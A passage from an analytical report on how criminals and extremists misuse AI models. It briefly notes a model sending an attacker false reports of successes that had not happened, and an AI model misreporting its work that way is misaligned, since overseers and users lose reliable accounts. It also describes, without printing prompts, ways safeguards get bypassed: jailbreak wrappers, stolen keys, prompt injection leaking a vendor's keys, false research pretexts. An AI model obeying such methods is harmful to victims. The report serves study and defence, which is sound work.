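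Anthropic rarely explains whether Claude refused these hackers' requests or how they got past any refusals, so the cases are poor evidence of how often attackers need a jailbreak. In other respects, they are better documented than the 2025 espionage campaign. Anthropic published technical indicators for several of them, and in July 2026 Microsoft had independently described one of the Russian-speaking group's methods, which used hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests' devices.

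### Stolen and resold access

Programs usually connect to a hosted model with an API key, a secret code that identifies which customer's account to charge. People often expose these keys by accident, for example by leaving them in published code or a phone app. Thieves search for exposed keys to use and sell. Anthropic says the stolen Claude keys in its cases came from customers, not from its own systems.

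Hackers can use a stolen key to get free computing under someone else's identity, and they can also sell it. The ShinyHunters affiliates used a key taken from one victim to attack other organisations for about three weeks. The activist rotated among many stolen keys, which mixed the malicious requests with those of the keys' owners.

A stolen key weakens account-level monitoring but is not a jailbreak, since the thief faces the same refusals and classifiers as the owner. The account belongs to a real customer, who may have passed every identity check and used it innocently for years. Closing it harms that customer, while the thief moves on to another key. Stolen keys also make bans less of a deterrent to anyone searching for a jailbreak, who can use up accounts without paying for them.

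Some criminals now target AI companies to get access to models. One Russian-speaking group used prompt injection to make an AI vendor's automated testing system reveal its keys to several developers' models. The group then tried similar attacks on about 30 AI companies in four days. Its stated goal was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but it failed in more than a dozen attempts by different routes.

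In December 2024, Microsoft sued a network it calls Storm-2139, alleging that it stole access to AI services and bypassed their safeguards. Members allegedly collected customers' exposed login details, used them to get into services including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, and sold access to others with instructions for making harmful images, such as sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. Two months later, Microsoft named four alleged members, in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It also got a court order to seize a website the network relied on. Legal action like this can disrupt a service that has sellers, customers and a website.

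### Criminal AI services

Other sellers offer their own chatbots, supposedly built for crime. *Malla*, a 2024 study by Zilong Lin and colleagues at Indiana University, examined 212 of these services and identified eight underlying models. Some services used open models without effective refusals. Others passed customers' requests to a commercial model along with a jailbreak prompt, and the researchers recovered 182 such prompts. A developer who blocks one of these prompts may therefore disable a whole service, at least until its owner finds another prompt.

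The original WormGPT appeared in 2023 and its seller soon withdrew it, but other people reused the name, so it may not show which model a product uses. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two later versions, which customers used through the messaging service Telegram. One was xAI's Grok with instructions to ignore its rules. The other was apparently Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Neither seller seems to have trained a new frontier model for criminals.

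Criminal customers may not get the model they pay for. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, and stole their Anthropic login details to sell to other resellers. Advertisements are therefore weak evidence of what criminals can do, but better evidence of what they want. When Google Threat Intelligence Group reviewed English- and Russian-language forums in 2025, almost every notable AI tool for sale offered help with phishing, which uses deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Sellers had also copied the pricing of legitimate software. They offered free versions with advertisements and charged a subscription for extra features.

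### The UK notice of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026) concerns software that lets a model carry out many steps of an attack by itself. Developers originally made these programs for red-teaming, but attackers were now running them on what the agency called "cheap, capable open models" or on models accessed through illegal resellers. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the most prominent program was Artex, and that the FBI had warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

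Attackers who use an open model may need only an old jailbreak or none at all. In *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, Johnson (2026) quotes Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike as saying that the safeguards on these older models are easy to overcome. If a model refuses, the hacker can start a new session and try again. CrowdStrike was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly left decisions to AI agents. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the hacker gave only basic instructions, and within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw.

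AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough, but the NCSC did not find that it had given attackers new methods. The weaknesses they exploited were all known, and the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The attacks were noisy, which makes them easier to detect, and the agency thinks standard security practice could have prevented nearly all of them.

This evidence is recent and imprecise, and neither Johnson nor Martin reports a count of attacks. Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) had reported that experts were not yet seeing exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. Both statements can be true, because AI-assisted attacks could increase sharply and still be a small share of the total.

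### How much jailbreaks add

The harm a jailbreak adds depends on what the attackers could have done without it. Suppose a gang breaks into 12 companies with a jailbroken frontier model and could have broken into 10 of them with an open model. Investigators will find that the gang used the frontier model in all 12 cases, but the jailbreak made only two of the break-ins possible.

For routine hacking, a jailbroken hosted model may well be only slightly more useful than an open-weight one. In an independent evaluation that Lawfare cites, the open-weight Kimi 2.5 was competitive on structured security tasks with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, released about two months earlier, but it was weaker at discovering and exploiting flaws. Jailbreaking the best hosted models therefore probably helps attackers most with the hardest work, such as finding unknown flaws. OpenAI said in October 2025 that attackers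 were using its models to speed up old methods rather than to gain new abilities, but models have become much better at hacking since then.

Criminals seem to want hosted models. They buy and sell stolen access to Claude, one group profited by passing off another model as Claude, and another put great effort into reaching an unreleased version. But stolen access would be attractive even if open models were equally capable, because someone else pays for the computing and gets the blame.

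Refusals can also limit the harm an operation does without stopping it. In another of Anthropic's 2026 cases, a Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic asked Claude to identify real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist used a story with anonymous sources instead. Someone willing to switch to a more compliant model might have managed to publish the names.

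### The attackers who get caught

Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a broader picture by analysing 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% had used Claude to develop tools for attacks, mostly malicious software. Only 6.5% had used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Most of the misuse that Anthropic detected and could describe was therefore preparation, and may not have led to an attack.

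The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed and how much damage resulted or could have resulted, so someone who builds working malicious software can score highly even without a known victim. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

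Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are moving towards more dangerous uses, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. In principle, it could explain all of it. Suppose that in each half-year 1,000 people use a model for serious hacking and 2,000 for minor hacking. If the company catches 10% of both groups, 33% of the accounts it bans are serious. If it then learns to catch 25% of the serious hackers and still catches 10% of the others, the share rises to 56% even though the hackers have not changed. The researchers also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, which may have over-represented heavy users.

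Developers may also overestimate some attacks. Their records include the model's messages to the hacker, and in the 2025 espionage campaign some of Claude's messages described successes that had not happened. Anthropic confirmed some of the campaign's break-ins, but other reported results are based only on the attackers' claims, such as the ShinyHunters affiliates' claim that they could control electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. Commercial interests can affect these accounts, as they can public jailbreak claims, because a developer can present each case as a success for its monitoring.

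Developers cannot observe private copies of open models, so their reports will overstate the role of hosted models in crime. Agencies such as the NCSC can learn about attacks from victims, whichever model the attacker used. But victims can rarely tell whether an attack involved a jailbroken model, and they are less likely to notice quiet attacks.

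## Use by terrorists and violent extremists

Hackers leave traces on their victims' networks, but someone who asks a chatbot about weapons may leave only a chat history, which the police will see only if they seize a device or get records from the company. Most of the public evidence comes from researchers who pose as extremists, from analysts who monitor extremist channels or interview former members, and from investigations after attacks. A successful test shows that help was available, but not that any extremist obtained it. Investigators who have an attacker's chat history can see what the attacker asked, but they can't tell from it whether the answer mattered.

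Extremists can also get much of what they want from AI without a jailbreak. Almost anyone can have a model translate a speech or explain how a drone works.

### Tests with extremist prompts

Gabriel Weimann, an Israeli scholar of terrorism and the media, and colleagues ran the best-known early test in July and August 2023. They put ten requests to five chatbots: ChatGPT running GPT-3.5, ChatGPT running GPT-4, Google's Bard, Perplexity and Nova. The requests covered divisive content, disinformation, recruitment, tactical knowledge and attack planning, with one direct and one indirect request on each subject. The researchers combined every request with each of eight jailbreak prompts from the internet and repeated each combination five times on each chatbot, for a total of 2,000 trials. They ran another 250 trials without a jailbreak.

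The chatbots gave a relevant answer in 50% of the trials with a jailbreak and 49% of those without, but the difference varied by type of request. Only 10% of recruitment requests succeeded without a jailbreak, compared with 21% across all recruitment trials, while requests about attack planning succeeded more often without one.

The plain requests may have succeeded so often because there was little reason to block some of them, such as one asking how to treat a gunshot wound without medical help. The researchers also counted any relevant answer as a success, however vague. Indirect wordings succeeded 65% of the time and direct ones 35%, but the researchers had already discarded indirect wordings that got no response, which inflated their success rate. A more reliable finding is that Perplexity and Nova answered 75% and 54% of requests, compared with 38% for ChatGPT, although all three ran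 on GPT-4 at the time. The safeguards a company adds to a model can therefore matter as much as the model.

All of these systems are obsolete, but *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) lists two later tests. Safeguards failed at meaningful rates on XGuard, a 2025 academic benchmark of 3,840 prompts about recruitment, propaganda, tactics and attacks. In February 2026 the security company Alice tested whether a lone attacker could get help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Its testers repeatedly got practical guidance by using jailbreaks that required no technical skill.

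The broadest recent test is the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which the London non-profit Tech Against Terrorism published in July 2026. The organisation's director, Hadley (2026), reports in *Guardrails Under Test* that it graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Each prompt was a single question, with no jailbreak or second attempt. The models refused outright in 57% of cases, and in another 15% they began with a refusal but then supplied the content. About a third of all answers gave what the graders considered usable help, beyond what a web search would easily provide.

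To make that comparison, the team had an AI agent search the web for each request and collect what a competent person could find in a similar time. The graders then judged how much the model's answer added to those results. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about the most dangerous weapons that went further than the search results. This is a low threshold, because one such answer out of roughly 90 was enough for a model to be counted.

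The team also varied the reason that the user gave. The models complied 17% of the time when a prompt stated a harmful purpose and 42% of the time when the same prompt claimed to be for research. The team does not call this a jailbreak, but falsely claiming to be doing research is the simplest form of the method described earlier, and it requires no skill.

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reports that the models refused roughly 80% of requests about explosives, but only roughly a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or buying firearms. Some of this difference is reasonable, since cooks and hunters also ask about knives and guns, but the low refusal rate for chemical weapons is harder to justify.

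The overall averages are a poor guide to any one model. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, and two Mistral models were among the worst. The sample included two altered models without refusal training, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received the same number of prompts, leaving these two out would reduce the share of answers that were not full refusals from 43% to about 39%. The test was in English only and covered 26 of about 150 kinds of misuse that Tech Against Terrorism had identified. The organisation also offers to help developers with such testing, so it has some interest in showing that they need it.

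### Questions that look harmless separately

In March 2026 CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a test of AI chatbots in which researchers posed as teenagers planning violence. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that Perplexity assisted in every response and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude discouraged violence in 76%.

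Some of the assistance was easy to find elsewhere, such as the campus maps ChatGPT gave a user asking about school violence. Providing them shows a failure to recognise danger more than it shows uplift. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* quotes a refusal that showed better judgment. The user had asked about revenge on bullies, then about school stabbings, then for a map of a particular school. When the user asked where to buy knives in the same city, the chatbot declined and cited the pattern of questions.

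The companies disputed the test or said they had since improved their products. According to SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks*, OpenAI described the method as adversarial tactics designed to get around safeguards, and Meta argued that simulated conversations did not reflect how people use its chatbot. Meta's objection is partly valid because a test cannot show how often real teenagers ask such things, but the cases described below show that some attackers do.

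### Propaganda, translation and recruitment

Extremists first used AI to produce text and images. DailyAI's *New report reveals how generative AI is being harnessed by terrorists* summarises early findings by Tech Against Terrorism. Islamic State supporters claimed to have used AI to transcribe and translate the group's propaganda, al-Qaeda-aligned media outlets published AI-generated posters, and neo-Nazi channels shared racist images. An Islamic State technical support group also published a guide to using AI tools securely.

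Most of this is ordinary use. Safeguards may block a request for an openly violent poster but usually allow a translation or a neutral background image. A group can also use an open-weight image generator.

It is uncertain how much the extra material helps extremists. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, accept that AI makes propaganda faster and cheaper to produce, but doubt that it wins many more recruits, because everyone else can produce more too and people's attention is limited. Jihadist groups also depend on recognised religious authority, which a machine-written text may lack. The three scholars add that radicalisation usually happens through personal relationships, and that nobody has yet shown how a group could automate it.

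A chatbot can still encourage someone who is already considering violence. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a crossbow, at Windsor Castle. He had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth with a chatbot that he regarded as his girlfriend. The known danger in that case was the chatbot's encouragement, which a filter for weapons information would not have prevented.

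Researchers have begun to test this separately. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) ran 180 conversations with ten systems, including companion apps, for *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, published in July 2026. *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* explains that the testers played users at three stages: curious about extremist ideas, already convinced, and considering harmful action. A model could do badly on such a test without revealing anything dangerous about weapons.

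### Advice and training among extremists

Extremists have also begun to teach each other how to use AI. *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms* (Neves, 2026) describes what the monitoring organisation Moonshot found in several movements. In June 2025, the Afghan branch of Islamic State presented AI as a morally neutral tool and recommended particular products. Jihadist Telegram channels published lessons on AI along with advice about encryption and surveillance. Islamic State supporters on another platform asked how to use "dark" models, which are sold or altered for illegal purposes.

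Other movements have different needs. Members of the sovereign citizen movement, who deny that the state has authority over them, shared prompts for getting the legal arguments they wanted and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Users of the message board 4chan shared ways to get around safeguards to make sexual images of people without their consent. In nihilistic networks, whose members pursue violence and cruelty for their own sake, sellers advertised AI tools for extortion and for exposing victims' personal details. Some of these sellers were also active in the criminal markets described earlier.

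These posts are good evidence of interest but weaker evidence of ability, because people who ask for advice on a public channel often have not succeeded on their own. Nor does an advertisement prove that the product works. Neves judges that extremists remain well behind cybercriminals in their use of AI.

The strongest evidence that a terrorist group has used jailbreaks comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the two factions of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement. Timm and colleagues cite her July 2026 study when they state that terrorist groups have used models in combat and daily operations. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes the study in detail.

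Former members described foreign trainers, some linked to Islamic State, who brought laptops and taught selected commanders to write prompts and jailbreaks. About 30 to 50 people attended one session. Both factions then set up specialist units that managed accounts and subscriptions on several services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Ordinary fighters generally had no direct access, so they passed questions to the unit or their commanders and received answers.

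The models sometimes refused requests about weapons, explosives and attack planning. Trained users then tried to work around the refusal, asked the foreign trainers for help or moved to another account. In their persistence, they were more like the hackers in the previous section than a lone user trying one prompt. A test that allows only one attempt will therefore underestimate what such a unit can obtain.

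The interviewees believed that AI had helped them make more powerful explosives and coordinate attacks by smaller groups. Juelich did not measure the improvement, and she does not claim that AI enabled any attack the group could not otherwise have carried out. Former members may also credit AI with gains that came from experience or human trainers. Some advice, or the group's use of it, turned out badly. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that one faction consulted AI about copying a film's motorcycle jumps to cross trenches, and that eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump.

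The study also describes older models. ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, before Anthropic and OpenAI introduced their strongest classifiers. But those classifiers might have made little difference, because the first ones focused on biological weapons. Some former members were open to using mass-casualty weapons, but Juelich found that the group's use of AI remained conventional.

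### Attacks in which someone consulted a model

Timm and colleagues cite two news reports as evidence of use by lone attackers. A CNN report covers the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025, and a BBC report covers a 2026 lawsuit in Florida that accuses OpenAI of letting ChatGPT aid mass shooters. Neither supports a claim about jailbreaks, because police in Las Vegas described a man who simply asked ChatGPT questions, and the lawsuit presents one side's allegations.

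These are the main cases in which investigators or later reports have described an attacker consulting a model:

| Case | Reported use | Jailbreak or refusal | Whether the help mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Questions to ChatGPT about explosives and other parts of the plan | No jailbreak reported. OpenAI said the model gave public information and warnings | Probably little |
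| Palm Springs, May 2025 | Questions about explosives to an unnamed chat program | Neither reported | Unclear |
| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | Alleged use of ChatGPT to prepare a school stabbing | Neither reported | Probably little for the attack itself |
| Tumbler Ridge, Canada, February 2026 | Alleged planning with ChatGPT | Neither reported | Unclear |

The Las Vegas attacker was a serving special forces soldier, so he probably needed a chatbot's help less than most people would. He died at the scene, and the FBI concluded that the case was apparently a suicide, which makes it a doubtful example of terrorism as well as of jailbreaking.

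The Palm Springs bomber died in his attack on a fertility clinic. Federal prosecutors charged another man with supplying him explosive materials, and their complaint cited records of the bomber's questions to an AI program. This is the case in which technical advice could most plausibly have mattered. But the bomber allegedly had a human accomplice and other sources of information, and the public record does not establish what the program contributed.

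In December 2025 a Finnish court found that a teenager had committed three attempted murders but was not criminally responsible because of his mental state, SOFX reports. Knife attacks need little technical knowledge, so if ChatGPT contributed, it more likely helped him develop his plans or his justification for them.

*Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* recounts that, in the Canadian case, OpenAI did not contact the local police about the future attacker, although its safety team had advised it to. Better resistance to jailbreaks would not have helped, because the company's review had apparently already identified the user as dangerous and the company only had to decide whether to tell anyone.

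Larger collections of cases show a similar pattern. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) presents a database of that year's plots and attacks. People had used AI to learn about subjects from security precautions to explosives, to make images of a planned attack, and to refine their tactics in conversation with it. Tech Against Terrorism has counted more than 30 public cases in which AI served as an "operational assistant" in terrorism, extremism or mass violence. It links these cases to more than 70 deaths, but the attackers might have killed as many people without AI.

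Some rise in such cases is inevitable as chatbots become common. If 30% of people in a country use one, about 30% of its attackers would be users too, even if no chatbot had ever helped with an attack. Researchers therefore need to separate attackers who happened to use AI from those who got something important from it. Some lists also include other technology. *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (The Algemeiner, 2025) describes a study that includes the New Orleans truck attack of January 2025. The driver had used smart glasses to film a street, which requires neither a jailbreak nor advice from a model.

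### Rare or seldom visible

Glazzard and colleagues make the best case that the danger is overstated. Terrorists tend to choose tools that are cheap, simple and reliable, and recent attackers have relied heavily on knives and vehicles. No one has confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation, despite years of expert warnings. Glazzard and colleagues argue that AI makes existing activities more efficient without giving terrorists fundamentally new abilities. Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, similarly described adoption as relatively slow, and CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts a result that is "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

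The number of known cases also seems small. Tech Against Terrorism's 30 or so cases come from the whole world and include mass violence that is not terrorism, while Europol's *EU TE-SAT 2026* (2026) records 45 terrorist attacks and 486 terrorism-related arrests in the European Union in 2025 alone.

Hadley replies that arrests and prosecutions are a lagging indicator, because they reflect conduct from months or years earlier and only in cases that led to a charge. Jailbreaks are even harder to observe, because cases drop out at each step between investigation and publication. Suppose, using invented proportions, that investigators recover an attacker's chats in half of all cases, study them closely in half of those, and publish enough to identify a jailbreak in a fifth of the cases they study closely. Only one jailbreak in 20 would then become public.

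The Nigerian study shows how much outsiders can miss. In May 2026 Glazzard and colleagues reported another scholar's view that jihadists did not appear to be using generative AI, since they had no operational need for it. Two months later Juelich described organised units that had been using it for years. Analysts who monitor public channels were unlikely to discover a few trained people with laptops in a remote camp. The finding comes from one movement, though, so it does not show that every group has such a unit.

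Hadley also argues that if terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, adaptable and hard to detect, as sceptics say, an open-weight model without refusals should suit them well. This is persuasive for small models, but the most capable ones need hardware that makes them less simple and less private to use. Boko Haram's units reportedly used well-known chatbots and put up with the refusals, perhaps because the chatbots were easier to use. That could change as small open-weight models improve.

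Developers have records that could resolve part of this disagreement, but they publish little about extremists. Neves notes that their misuse reports deal mostly with cybercriminals. Heath found that the main risk frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not treat terrorism as a separate category, although OpenAI's mentions terrorists in connection with mass-casualty weapons. The companies do prohibit terrorism in their rules, and OpenAI and Anthropic have included extremism in some of their tests. Heath proposes that companies share jailbreak patterns and other signs of terrorist misuse through an industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. The forum's shared database is currently built around known images, videos and other content, so it is little use for recognising someone trying to get past a refusal.
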